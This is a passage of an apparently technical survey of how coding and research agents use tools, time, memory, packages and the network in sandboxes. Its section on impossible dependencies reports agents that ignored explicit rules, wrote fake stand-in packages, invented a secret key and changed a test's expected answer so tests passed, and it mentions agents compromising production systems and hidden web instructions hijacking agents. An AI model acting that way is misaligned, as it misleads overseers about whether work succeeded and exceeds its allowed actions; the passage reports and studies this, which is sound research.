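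The current version of the paper revises the first version's physics scores for all seven models and all its scores for the two Qwen models. Qwen3-Coder's gain in mathematics changed from 24.2 points to 15.5, and Kimi K2's result in physics changed from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.7. On long documents, Qwen3-4B fell from 30.8% to 5.8% in the first version but rises slightly in the current one. The overall usage rates did not change, so some of the rates may describe different runs from those behind the accuracy table. This matters most for physics, where every score changed.

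### Reproducing published social science

Most of these benchmark questions have short answers. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents a longer scientific task, redoing the statistical analysis in a published paper without seeing the paper or its code. They chose 48 papers in economics and political science whose results other researchers had already reproduced. A language model described each paper's methods without the results and blanked the numbers in the paper's tables. The agent received this description, the original data and the empty tables, and had to write a Python script to fill each table. The original authors had mostly used the statistical languages Stata or R.

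The rules forbade agents from fetching the paper or its code from the web, or opening files outside their workspace. The originals were on the same machine, so the researchers audited the runs. A program scanned the file paths and web addresses each agent used, a language model reviewed the run, and the researchers inspected suspicious cases and repeated any run with a leak. A separate audit looked for results the agent had typed in rather than calculated from the data. Cheng and colleagues' prompt prohibits the same shortcut, but the prompt alone doesn't show whether agents complied.

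Kohler and colleagues compared seven combinations of model and harness. Depending on the combination, 75% to 91% of the agents' coefficients had the same sign as in the original paper. Always guessing "positive" would have matched 68%. With the best combination, GPT-5.4 in the open-source harness OpenCode, over 80% of coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value.

The researchers had a language model assign each of the agents' actions to one of six categories: execution, reading, navigation, search, writing or other. Execution was the most common action for most combinations, followed by a mixture of reading and writing. By character count, writing accounted for most of the text and execution for nearly all the rest. Reading accounted for very little because a command to open a file is a few words long, while a script may run to hundreds of lines.

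The split between writing and execution also depends on how each model runs its code. GPT-5.4 mostly put its Python code directly in a shell command, while GLM-5, an open-weight model, saved a script before running it. The same analysis therefore counts as execution for GPT-5.4 and as writing followed by execution for GLM-5. None of the six categories isolates downloads or numerical work, so these shares can't be compared with the rates for mathematics or chemistry. They do suggest that data analysis involves a lot of looking at files as well as calculating.

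GPT-5.4 in OpenCode made more than twice as many tool calls as the other combinations of model and harness, and many of the extra calls read files. The same model in mini-SWE-agent had the lowest rate of matching signs, 75%. Kohler and colleagues tested whether more effort went with better results by relating the number of tokens in each run to the paper's grade, on a scale from 0 to 5. Among runs on the same paper, twice as many tokens went with a grade 0.17 points higher. When the researchers also accounted for differences between the combinations, the figure fell to 0.10 and was only marginally significant (p = 0.099). Much of the apparent benefit of using more tokens therefore comes from differences between the systems. The agents also determined how many tokens they used, so even the remaining association may not be causal.

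An agent's analysis may also vary from run to run. The researchers ran Claude Code and Codex three times each on 20 papers. More than 80% of tables stayed within one letter grade across the runs, but 25–32% of the paired coefficients differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error.

Many of the errors began with gaps in the published methods, which left the agent to choose a calculation. One paper reported an F-statistic, a measure used in testing statistical models, but didn't specify which of several versions it was. Claude Code used the value its Python library supplied and got a D. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode worked out which version the paper had used, wrote the calculation itself, and got a B. Because both agents computed an F-statistic, a count of their actions would not distinguish the right calculation from the wrong one.

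## What do agents spend their actions on in software work?

In software work, agents spend about half of their actions finding, reading and changing files. But a much smaller number of slow commands, especially tests, take up most of their time in the sandbox. Large logs of developers' everyday sessions show which calls agents make, and smaller experiments in containers show how much time and memory those calls use.

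### Two million tool calls

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents on public GitHub projects. The data run to September 2026 and contain 1,996,558 tool calls. Each call belongs to one category, so the shares are percentages of all calls, not of turns.

| Kind of call | Share of calls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Shell, uncategorised | 15.7% | `sed`, `sleep`, `docker`, `for` |
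| Reading with a dedicated tool | 14.7% | `Read` |
| Editing with a dedicated tool | 14.0% | `Edit`, `apply_patch` |
| Shell, files and folders | 12.3% | `cd`, `ls`, `cat`, `rm` |
| Git and GitHub | 10.5% | `git`, `gh` |
| Searching text | 7.7% | `Grep`, `rg` |
| Shell, building and running code | 5.9% | `python`, `go`, `npm`, `make` |
| Subagents and task lists | 5.7% | `Agent`, `TaskUpdate` |
| Writing whole files | 2.3% | `Write` |
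| Shell, network | 1.6% | `ssh`, `curl` |
| Everything else | 9.6% | planning, questions to the user, add-on tools |

The shell rows and Git together make up 46% of calls. Commands seem to be categorised by their first word, because the uncategorised row includes words such as `for`, `set` and `source`, which usually introduce other commands. If so, `cd app && npm test`, which opens a folder and runs its tests, counts as a file command. The 5.9% for building and running code is therefore probably too low, and tests have no separate row.

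The editing row has a similar gap, because agents can also edit files from the shell, and those with only a terminal must. In the terminal trajectories of *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), writing a file with `cat` accounts for 29.2% of 153,496 "action" commands, ahead of `python3` at 18.3%. Under Baumann and colleagues' categories, these writes would probably fall in the same row as `ls`, not in the editing row.

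The sessions come from 589 volunteers who installed a logging tool made by the company Entire. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and about 16% came from Entire's own code repository. The volunteers were doing their ordinary work, mostly outside controlled sandboxes, so no experimenter had fixed the software, memory or network access in advance. The dataset probably contains too few failures, because the log may never reach it if a developer abandons all of the agent's work.

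The mix of actions also depends on what users ask for. A language model labelled the intent of each prompt, classifying 18.2% as requests for help understanding existing code, 12.6% as Git requests, 12.1% as debugging and another 12.1% as requests for new code. The Git requests make Git's large share of calls less surprising. Benchmark tasks, by contrast, don't usually require an agent to commit or publish its work. Even when the user asked the agent to write, restructure or connect code, only 19% of calls edited an existing file and 3.5% created a new one.

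A benchmark made up entirely of editing tasks gives a different picture. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, generated small programs and asked for changes such as passing a new parameter down a chain of functions. They ran six models in GitHub Copilot's harness and had a small language model label the purpose of each tool call:

- editing, 36%
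- reading, 22%
- analysing how the program fits together or behaves, 14%
- searching, 11%
- testing, 8%
- everything else, 9%

The editing share is more than twice that in the volunteers' sessions. Some of the difference comes from the tasks, which all require an edit and use synthetic programs. The labels also differ, because Balepur and colleagues classify a call by its purpose. They count an edit made with `sed` as an edit, whereas Baumann and colleagues would leave it among the uncategorised shell commands.

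### From reading to editing to testing

After a user's request, an agent usually begins by inspecting the project. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the first calls are often file reads, file-name searches and Git commands. Edits and build commands become more common as the work goes on. The last call before the agent replies is most often a Git command that commits or publishes the result, although edits and other shell commands are also common.

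The experiments show much the same order. In *AgentCgroup*, reads are concentrated in the first 30% of a run and shell commands peak between 40% and 80%, while edits are spread fairly evenly. Balepur and colleagues found that 69% of reads came before the first edit, so agents also go back to reading code after they start changing it.

Many everyday requests are too short to follow this pattern. In *TraceLab*'s log of 43 developers' sessions, requests led to an average of 10.8 tool calls, but the median was two.

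Users sometimes stop the agent as it moves from planning to editing. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the call that Claude Code uses to mark the end of planning makes up only 0.1% of calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of the cases where a user interrupted the agent.

Larger tasks don't necessarily lead to more edits. Balepur and colleagues increased the size of their tasks in four ways. Reading and analysis grew in three, but editing grew in only one, where the prompt contained more separate instructions. Even when an agent had to change up to 200 functions, it could write one script to change them all, though it still had to understand the code well enough to write the script. The researchers also examined published runs on SWE-bench Verified, where the number of reading and analysis calls predicted failure slightly better than the number of lines edited (correlations with accuracy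 of −0.20 and −0.16). Both correlations are weak, and a hard task may cause both the extra reading and the failure.

### A few slow commands take most of the time

*AgentCgroup* measured how long these actions took by running Claude Code in containers on tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of real GitHub problems. Of the 144 runs, 111 used GLM-4.7-Flash on a local graphics processor and 33 used Claude Haiku 4.5 on a subset of the same tasks. Shell commands took 98.8% of the time spent on tool calls with GLM and 80.6% with Haiku, which also passed some work to subagents.

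Running tests took 73.3% of shell time with Haiku and 44.5% with GLM. Package installation took about 10% with both models, and short pieces of Python took another 27.0% with GLM. Tools took only a minority of total running time, excluding start-up, so tests took very roughly 12% of that total with Haiku and 15% with GLM.

Start-up took 31–48% of the time from launch to finish, mostly because Podman, the program that ran the containers, had to remap user IDs in images averaging 3.5 GB. Smaller images or a different container system could avoid much of this delay.

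A slow command can outweigh a very large number of quick ones. *AgentLens*, which ran ten agent frameworks on the same 11 coding tasks, reports these median durations:

| Command | Median duration |
|---|---|
| `grep` | 2.9 milliseconds |
| `python` | 40.7 milliseconds |
| `pip` | 4,212 milliseconds |

A typical `pip` call takes as long as about 1,450 typical searches. A failed `pip` call doesn't save much time, because it still takes about three seconds. A failed search or Python command usually ends early and takes much less time.

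The share of total time that tools take varies between studies. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) found that local commands took an average of 39% of the time across three coding benchmarks with Gemini 3 Flash. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), where agents worked under a fixed time budget, tools took 54–73% of the time with every model. *TraceLab* reports that tools took 59.8% of the time between a user's request and the agent's answer.

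*TraceLab*'s figure, however, includes more than computation in a sandbox. It also includes time spent waiting for subagents, which are generating text, and for users to answer the agent's questions. For Claude Code, it includes delays around a command as well, such as waiting for permission to run it, because the logs record only when a call began and when its result came back. For Codex, whose logs record execution time separately, such delays made up 18.6% of the time between call and result.

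A tool's name may show little about what took the time. Codex has a tool called `write_stdin`, which sends input to a running command or waits for it to finish. It accounts for about a quarter of the timed Codex calls in *TraceLab* but three-quarters of their total duration. The slow work is whatever the earlier command started, which could be a test suite or an hour-long experiment.

### Repeated test runs

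Agents often run the same tests repeatedly. *AgentCgroup* found groups of three or more consecutive shell calls with the same test command in 85% of Haiku's tasks (28 of 33) and 97% of GLM's (108 of 111). GLM averaged 3.9 such groups per task, and its longest group had 56 calls. Repetition took 7.4% of total time with Haiku and 20.5% with GLM.

The paper calls these groups "retry loops", but they may be less wasteful than that name implies. The definition requires only the *shell* calls to be consecutive, and Claude Code has a separate editing tool, so repeated tests apparently still count as a retry loop when the agent changes the code between them. Running a test, fixing the code and running the test again is ordinary programming. Fifty-six runs in a row suggest that an agent is stuck, but the 85% and 97% could include plenty of useful work.

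Agents may not need to run all these tests. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) hid the test runners from two small coding agents on 30 tasks, so they couldn't run the projects' own tests. One agent solved 19 tasks without the test runners and 17 with them, and the other solved 17 either way. These results give no sign that the agents depended on the tests, but an experiment with only 30 tasks could easily miss a modest benefit, and the runs with and without test runners came from different batches.

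Agents also run some tests because they are instructed to. Many projects include a file of instructions for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents ran significantly more tests and explored more of the project when such a file was present. A high test count may therefore reflect the project's instructions as much as the agent's own habits.

### Memory comes in short bursts

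*AgentCgroup* found a steady memory use of about 185 MB, mostly for Claude Code itself, which runs inside the container. When the agent runs a test or installs something, the total typically rises to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two. The most extreme task, on a medical imaging library called pydicom, peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB.

The memory a command uses depends on what it does, not on which tool issues it, since the same shell tool can run `git status` or a whole test suite. File exploration added 4.5 MB on average and Git commands added 13.5 MB. For tests, the 95th percentile of the increase (exceeded only one time in twenty) was 518 MB with Haiku and 234 MB with GLM. For package installation, it was about 233 MB. Averages and 95th percentiles aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

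The number of turns had almost no correlation with peak memory, so it is no better as a guide. An agent can read files for an hour without needing much memory, then exceed a tight limit by running one test. If the operator sets the limit near the average, that test may fail, or the system may kill the agent's process and lose its work so far. Reserving enough for the peak avoids this but leaves most of the memory idle.

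Choi and colleagues measured much lower memory use in their coding containers, with averages of 2–73 MB and peaks of 9–156 MB, depending on the benchmark. Their agent program ran outside the tool containers, so these figures exclude the 185 MB baseline. In addition, two of their three benchmarks consist of self-contained programming problems, which need less software than a large project and its tests.

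Choi and colleagues also disagree with *AgentCgroup* about which resource runs out first when many agents share a machine. *AgentCgroup* estimated from single runs that memory would run out well before processor time, so that a machine with 128 GB of memory would have room for only 32–64 agents. Choi and colleagues replayed many tasks at once. The processors reached their limit first on SWE-bench, and the disk did on BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python problems. Their direct test is better evidence than an estimate from single runs, although the result clearly depends on the tasks and the machine.

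*AgentLens* attributes 53% of the variation in peak memory to the choice of framework and only 4% to the task. In *AgentCgroup*, however, peak memory varied twentyfold between tasks even though every run used Claude Code. *AgentLens* has only 11 tasks, perhaps none as demanding as the pydicom problem, so its 4% shouldn't be taken as a general estimate of the task's effect.

### The same work in different frameworks

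The mix of commands varies widely between frameworks, the harnesses and libraries that developers use to build agents. *AgentLens* gave ten frameworks the same tasks and used DeepSeek's models throughout. It classified each tool call by the most common commands that ran during it.

| Framework | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| SmoLAgents | `python` 55% |
| SWE-agent | `grep` 30%, `cat` 19%, `find` 17% |
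| AutoGen, LangGraph, MetaGPT | `python` 26–40%; `grep`, `cat` and `find` together 40–58% |
| Agno | "other" 53% |
| CAMEL | "other" 54% |

The same action can be recorded under different commands in different frameworks, so the command counts don't show that agents in SmoLAgents calculate more or that agents in SWE-agent search more. SmoLAgents is built for agents that act by writing Python, so a file search can appear as `python`. SWE-agent offers tools for exploring a project, and the same search appears as `grep` or `find`. In Agno and CAMEL, many calls go through the framework's own code and leave no recognisable shell command, so they are counted as "other".

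The frameworks also differ in how much work each tool call does. MetaGPT starts a median of 117 programs per call, compared with three in CAMEL. Errors further distort the counts, because an agent may respond to one by installing a missing package, looking for the right test command or correcting its syntax. These steps add commands without necessarily bringing the agent closer to a solution. A typical run had about 182 errors in SWE-agent, 118 in MetaGPT and fewer than ten in most of the other frameworks.

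Badertdinov and Golubev make a better comparison because their parser maps different tools to a shared set of actions. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 at the same reasoning effort on the same 110 tasks, once in a generic harness similar to SWE-agent and once in Claude Code.

| | Generic harness | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per run | 33.2 | 39.8 |
| Reading files | 25.8% | 23.9% |
| Changing files | 16.1% | 17.1% |
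| Inspecting changes with Git | 3.9% | 1.3% |

The shares of actions spent reading and changing files differ by no more than two percentage points between the harnesses, even though the model used different commands (`sed -n` accounted for 61.0% of reads in the generic harness and 2.8% in Claude Code). The harness also affected the number of actions and how often the agent reviewed its changes. This comparison covers only one model and two harnesses, but it suggests that much of the variation in *AgentLens* comes from how frameworks carry out an action, not from what the agent is trying to do.

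## When do agents install packages or send network requests?

Agents usually install a package because a program failed without it or because the task needs something the sandbox can't yet do. Both reasons appear in the chemistry run described earlier, which Cheng and colleagues published only in part. Agents used external resources in 18.4% of chemistry turns, a larger share than in any other domain.

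The agent needed the properties of some molecules but had only their names. It installed RDKit, which can calculate such properties from a molecule's structure, but a version conflict with NumPy kept the library from loading. The agent had requested the package by its old name, `rdkit-pypi` (now `rdkit`), so it may have got an outdated build. It later installed Java and then OPSIN, a Java program that converts systematic chemical names into structures, after checking GitHub for the latest release.

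Much of this work is a repair loop. The agent installs a package, tries to use it, reads the error message and chooses the next command. Some messages make the next step obvious. If Python reports "No module named bcrypt", installing `bcrypt` will probably fix the problem. A version conflict leaves more options, because the agent can replace either package, look for another tool or write the code itself. Each attempt costs another turn and often another download. (In *AgentCgroup*'s coding runs, installation took about 10% of shell time.)

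In the chemistry run, the agent installed some software to add a missing function rather than to fix a fault. RDKit doesn't convert systematic names into structures, so the agent would have needed OPSIN or something like it even if RDKit had loaded at once. It needed Java only to run OPSIN. Cheng and colleagues printed only five of the turns, so it is unclear whether the agent ever got RDKit working.

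A repair loop responds only to problems that produce an error. A package with a security hole usually installs and runs normally, so nothing prompts the agent to replace it. An agent can also get rid of an error message without fixing its cause.

### Can operators predict which packages an agent will need?

An operator who knew the full list of packages a session would need could install them beforehand and close the network. Sivaraman and colleagues tested how much of the list is known after the first turn, and found that 30.8% of 6,833 sessions had new imports after that turn. The sessions were runs on agent benchmarks, general data-science tasks, and debugging of failing code, but the paper doesn't give the number of each. The figure mostly describes data analysis in Python, and it could be quite different for web development or system administration.

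In the other 69.2% of sessions, the first turn already imported everything the agent would use. Where agents did add packages later, they went on doing so until turn 3.7 on average, so the list usually settled early. (These are imports, so many of the packages may already have been in the image.)

The most popular packages are easy to guess, but the exact combinations vary widely. Sivaraman and colleagues analysed the imports of 15,299 scripts, some from the data-science sites Kaggle and Hugging Face and others written by language models. Among 9,325 of these scripts, a single prepared sandbox built around NumPy, pandas and scikit-learn was the best starting point for 83%. Of those 7,775 scripts, 1,731 matched its contents exactly. When the researchers grouped similar scripts into clusters, they found 2,472 different sets of packages, three-quarters of which occurred only once.

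Installing every package on demand is slow. Starting from a bare Python image and installing what each script needed took 7.31 hours for 1,535 test scripts, or about 17 seconds per script. A large image with the common packages already installed cut this to 2.07 hours, or about 5 seconds per script, most of it spent loading the packages. Sivaraman and colleagues' system keeps copies of sandboxes with popular packages already in memory. This worked less well when the tasks changed, with the average time rising from 0.77 seconds on scripts like those the system was designed around to 1.86 seconds on a separately generated set.

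### Packages missing from the list

A program that runs in the agent's sandbox may not run elsewhere. Other users need a list of the packages to install, such as Python's `requirements.txt`. If the agent leaves a package off that list, its tests can still pass because the package it installed earlier is still in the sandbox.

Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, tested such lists in clean environments. They gave the same 100 prompts to Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which produced 300 projects. Forty of the prompts were for Python projects, 35 for JavaScript and 25 for Java, and every prompt required a complete list of dependencies with their versions. The researchers then installed only what each agent had listed and tried to run the project. They reset the machine between projects so that leftover packages couldn't help the next one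 run.

Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran without any changes. The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java. Among the Java projects, 80% of Claude Code's ran, compared with 28% of Gemini's and 24% of Codex's. There were only 25 Java projects per agent, but the gap between Claude Code and the other two is unlikely to be due to chance.

Missing packages caused few of the failures. Of the 95 projects that didn't run, 50 had bugs in the code, 16 were too malformed to process, 10 failed because the agent had left a package off the list, and 4 clashed with the system. The other 15 had various problems, including version conflicts. The paper's text puts the share of projects with incomplete lists at 13%, but its tables give 13 projects (4.3%). The breakdown by agent and language adds up to 13 projects, so 4.3% is probably correct.

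For the failed projects, Vangala and colleagues used a repair loop much like an agent's. They ran the program, installed the package named in the error message and tried again, making small code fixes when necessary. Missing packages typically took two or three rounds to fix. The researchers didn't count the repaired projects as successes. An agent that tested its project in a fresh sandbox could presumably make the same repairs and add the missing packages to the project's dependency list.

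In the paper, a Python project that lists 3 packages loads an average of 37. Most packages depend on others, which the installer fetches automatically, so the difference doesn't mean that the agents forgot 34 packages. In one machine-learning project, the agent listed scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib, and the running program loaded 52 packages. The code also imported NumPy, which the agent hadn't listed, but the project still ran because all three listed packages require it.

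The size of the gap is also uncertain. The paper gives ratios of loaded to listed packages of 12.3 for Python, 9.7 for JavaScript and 18.4 for Java, but a chart shows 2.5, 1.0 and 9.5. The paper's headline ratio of 13.5 is the average of the higher set, and 37 is roughly 3 times 12.3. Either way, one `pip install` can bring in many packages that the agent never chose, even though a log of its actions records a single command.

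### Old and vulnerable versions

A complete list of dependencies can still include bad versions. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to solve 1,000 Python problems from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The models answered once and couldn't run anything, so the study measures what they write before seeing any error messages.

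One prompt told the model to put a version number in a comment beside each import, and another told it to write a separate `requirements.txt`. Models gave versions for 27–95% of library uses with the first prompt and 6–59% with the second. GPT-5.4 had the largest drop, from 95.2% to 6.5%. When `requirements.txt` gives no version for a library, the installer normally picks the newest compatible version, so the same file can install different software next year.

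The versions that models did specify were often old. Depending on the model, the median version in the comments came out 9 to 31 months before the end of the training data. Qwen3.5-397B had the most recent training data and the longest lag. Models also tended to specify the same version of a package. For `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, 75% of the version comments gave 2.31.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that versions that have been popular for years appear in far more training text than new ones.

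About 11% of the library uses in the comments did not match any published release. For example, models repeatedly specified version 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, although that package's version numbers have four parts, as in 4.8.0.74. An agent would discover this mistake when it tried to install the package.

Other versions existed but wouldn't install together, or no longer worked with the study's version of Python. With version comments, between 19.7% and 63.2% of answers, depending on the model, passed a check that installed the packages and looked for mismatches between the code and the libraries. Failed installation was the most common problem overall, affecting 124 of 1,000 tasks for GPT-5.4 and 472 for Qwen3-235B. This is partly because the models prefer old versions, and some old packages rely on a module that Python removed in version 3.12. An agent in a sandbox could probably fix many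 of these failures by trying other versions, so the rates don't predict how often agents fail.

Security flaws don't stop a package from installing. For example, version 41.0.3 of the `cryptography` library installs normally but has seven publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. With version comments, 37–56% of tasks involved at least one version with a known vulnerability. Depending on the model, 72–91% of the vulnerabilities were public before its training data ended.

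These exposure rates are pushed up because Wang and colleagues included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability. When a model gave no version, they counted the vulnerabilities in the newest release as of February 2026. GPT-5.4 gave almost no versions in `requirements.txt`, yet 28.1% of its tasks there counted as exposed, compared with 46.2% when it wrote version comments. Most of the 28.1% must therefore come from the newest releases, and the difference of about 18 points is a better estimate of the exposure added by the model's own version choices.

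The substitution also weakens the evidence that models share the same bad habits. The most common vulnerable version in the results is Django 6.0.1, with 400 appearances across all ten models. It came out in January 2026, after the training data of nearly all these models ended, so most of those appearances are probably substitutions. The models' agreement on `requests` 2.31.0 is more convincing because that release is much older.

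Telling models in the prompt to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them versions from an outside source substantially reduced vulnerabilities. This is consistent with models recalling popular version numbers, since an instruction to be careful doesn't identify which versions are safe. An agent with network access could look the versions up in a vulnerability database, but nothing in an ordinary repair loop would prompt it to do so.

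### When a package is impossible to get

Sometimes an agent can't install a package because it is on a company's private server or requires a password that the agent doesn't have. Matter (2026) built small software projects with this problem for *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a project report from Uppsala University. The agent had to set up each project so that its tests would run. Without the package, the tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake replacement or changed the tests.

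The agents usually tried a normal installation first. When that failed, they wrote a stand-in package with the right name and just enough code to pass the tests. In SetupX, a published harness for setting up software projects, the model Qwen3.5-Plus did this in all 16 runs without a rule against it. When the prompt explicitly prohibited writing a replacement and told the agent to report that the setup was impossible, it still wrote a stand-in in 15 of 24 runs.

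Some agents broke the rule after mentioning it. In one run, the agent noted that it wasn't allowed to create a replacement, then decided that it should supply the package anyway because the tests needed it. It described this as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". (Such text shows what the model wrote before acting, which may not be why it acted.)

Programmers often replace an unavailable service with a simple stand-in during testing, and an agent that has to make the tests pass might reasonably do the same. Matter therefore ran a version in which the agent only had to report whether the tests passed. In all 24 runs on the impossible projects, it still wrote a stand-in. In another case, a test needed a secret key that wasn't in the project. The agent invented a key, wrote a package that returned it and changed the test's expected answer to match, which is hard to defend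 as ordinary testing.

Matter wrote a simpler harness and tried several countermeasures with two models. Each cell gives the number of runs, out of 16, in which the tests passed on an impossible project.

| Countermeasure | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| Policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
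| Policy, reporting tool and a rule against stand-in packages | 2 | 0 |
| Prompt that prohibits stand-ins and says to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| The same prompt, with a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

A specific rule worked much better than a general one. Qwen also needed a way to stop. With the prompt alone, it wrote a replacement in only three of 16 runs, but in the other 13 it kept working until the 60-step limit. When the package was available, both models still set up a similar project correctly in every run, so the countermeasures don't seem to have made them give up too easily.

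The best countermeasure didn't work in other harnesses without further changes. Repo2Run, another published setup agent, reminds the model after every step to get the tests to pass. Adding the new instructions to its existing prompt didn't help. The tests passed in all 16 runs, compared with 15 of 16 before. The number of passing runs fell to zero only after Matter also replaced the prompt and removed the reminder. In SetupX, the number fell from 15 to zero once the model could issue commands and reports as structured tool calls.

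These experiments are small and use projects designed to be impossible, so they don't show how often agents invent packages in ordinary work. They do suggest a risk for operators who close the network. If an agent can't download a package and has no clear way to say so, it may write a substitute, and passing tests won't reveal the problem.

### How often do coding agents use the network?

The large log of coding sessions from Baumann and colleagues gives a rough minimum for how often agents use the network. Of 1,996,558 calls, 31,556 (1.6%) were shell commands for networking, such as `curl`, `wget` and `ssh`, and 6,979 (0.3%) were to dedicated tools for searching the web and fetching pages. Together they make up 1.9% of calls, or about two per session on average, although they are probably spread very unevenly across sessions.

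Actual network use is almost certainly higher, because several other categories contain calls that may contact another machine:

- Git and GitHub commands (10.5% of calls) include uploading and downloading code.
- Commands for building and running software (5.9%) include `npm`, `uv` and `cargo`, which can fetch packages.
- Tools from servers that users have added themselves (1.4%) often connect to outside services.
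- Uncategorised shell commands (15.7%) include `docker` and `gcloud`, which can download images or control cloud machines.

Many Git commands only compare or record files on the same machine, and most runs of a Python script probably need no network. Adding all the calls in the first three categories would therefore raise the total to about 20%, which is far too high an estimate.

The 1.9% isn't a strict minimum for outside traffic, because it includes some requests that never leave the machine. Web developers often use `curl` to check a server running on their own computer, and the log counts this as a network command. The missing categories probably outweigh this error. One Git upload per session would add about 0.9 percentage points, since sessions average about 111 calls.

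The percentage is also a poor guide to the share of tasks that involve the network at all, which was 40% in Bühler and colleagues' experiment. The 1.9% is not comparable with the 18.4% for chemistry, which is a share of turns and includes package installation.

### What do agent products allow by default?

Most major products restrict network access by default, but they differ in whether an agent can still install packages.

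OpenAI's defaults are the strictest. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a task in Codex's cloud version begins with a setup script that has full internet access, but the agent then starts with its own access off. By default, the agent can therefore use anything the script installed but can't fetch a package it later finds it needs. The Codex app, command-line program and editor extension also keep the network off in their default sandbox mode, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains. Users can turn on network access in both the cloud version and these other tools.

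Anthropic and GitHub instead use allowlists, or lists of sites the agent may reach. Cloud sessions of Claude Code start with the "Trusted" setting, which allows a set of approved sites, including the public package registries that installers download from. Claude Science, a product for researchers, runs its analysis code behind a similar filter. Users can switch off any group of sites on its list except the one for package management, according to Anthropic's *Network requirements*.

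GitHub puts its Copilot cloud agent behind a firewall with a recommended allowlist and always permits the addresses that Copilot needs to work with GitHub. If the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to its proposed code change, where reviewers can see it (GitHub, *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent*, 2025). GitHub's separate system for running agents in automated workflows has a default allowlist that covers basic infrastructure, including Ubuntu and common package mirrors. Users can add entries for the Python and JavaScript registries (GitHub's *Network Permissions* gives the syntax).

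OpenAI's toolkit for building agents works with sandboxes from many companies, and OpenAI refers developers to each company's documentation for the details of isolation. Two agents built with the toolkit could therefore have very different network access by default.

OpenAI gives reasons for keeping network access off. A web page may contain hidden instructions that hijack the agent, the agent may leak code or passwords, and it may download malware or material with a restrictive licence. Agents can also harm systems outside the sandbox. Matter cites a reported case in which agents given impossible tasks looked for workarounds and compromised production infrastructure at Hugging Face.

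An allowlist helps against leaks and hostile web pages but does little about bad packages. The old version of `cryptography` with seven known vulnerabilities comes from the Python registry PyPI, so a list that permits PyPI also permits that download. Blocking it would require a filter that checks package versions as well as addresses.

### Could an agent look up the answers to a benchmark?

Open network access also complicates evaluation, because an agent could find a public benchmark's answers online instead of solving the problems. Cheng and colleagues reworded the problems, which helps against searches for the exact text, but an agent could still look up facts in a public database.

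In chemistry, it is particularly hard to separate using a tool from looking up the answer. In Cheng and colleagues' PubChem demonstration, the agent looks up the structure that the question asks for. This is a sensible use of the sandbox, since a working chemist might do the same, but as a test of chemical knowledge it mainly shows that the agent can query a database. The model answering without tools had no such database, so the two scores are hard to compare on such questions.

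Coding benchmarks have a similar problem even when agents can reach only package registries. Their tasks often come from real bugs in public projects, and later releases of those projects contain the fix. An agent could install a newer release without intending to cheat and end up with the corrected code on its disk.

An evaluator can block network access and preinstall the necessary packages in the image, as many coding benchmarks do. This prevents online lookups during the run, but the evaluator has to anticipate which packages agents will need. With no network and the same basic image, the agent in the chemistry run would have had neither Java nor OPSIN and would have had to work out the structures itself.

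## How do agents read, search and write files?

An agent can work with a file far longer than its context window because it doesn't have to read the whole file. It can search for a word, open a few dozen lines around a match, and write a script to collect the same kind of information from many places. This saves a lot of tokens on long documents, but it doesn't improve every model's answers. When an agent works on code, the commands it uses to read and edit files depend on both the model and the harness.

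### Searching a long report

Cheng and colleagues published four turns from a run on their long-document benchmark. The agent had a folder of industry reports, more than 100,000 tokens in all, and had to extract information about infringements in different industries.

- In turn 5, it listed the folder with `ls -la`. One report was 146,781 bytes long and another 29,048.
- In turn 8, it ran `grep -n -i 'infringement'`, which prints every line containing the word, with its line number. The matches included lines 26 and 252.
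- In turn 9, it ran `sed -n '240,280p'` to print the 41 lines around the second match. They included a sentence about 12 infringement notices.
- In turn 15, it wrote a Python script to split the text into sentences and pick out those that mentioned both an infringement and an industry.

The search is quick but literal. A `grep` for "infringement" misses a paragraph that says "breach" or "penalty", so the agent has to guess the author's wording. The script has a similar weakness, because its pattern captures every word between the previous punctuation mark and "industry". That is often much more than the industry's name, so the agent would probably have had to clean up the results.

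This run also suggests that the file-use rate for long documents, 26.2% of turns, is an undercount. The printed matching rules include `grep` and `cat` but not `ls` or `sed`, so turns 5 and 9 may not have counted as file operations.

### Documents in the prompt or in files

Cheng and colleagues' main comparison changed both whether the model had a sandbox and where the documents were. They also ran a test that gave the model a sandbox both times and changed only the location of the documents. The table adds the scores without a sandbox. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

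| Model | No sandbox, documents in prompt | Sandbox, documents in prompt | Sandbox, documents in files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.5 | 11.9 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8 | 16.8 | 63.8 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 52.3 | 61.0 | 58.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 60.3 | 51.0 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24.6 | 30.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.6 | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Average | 47.6 | 35.6 | 49.6 |

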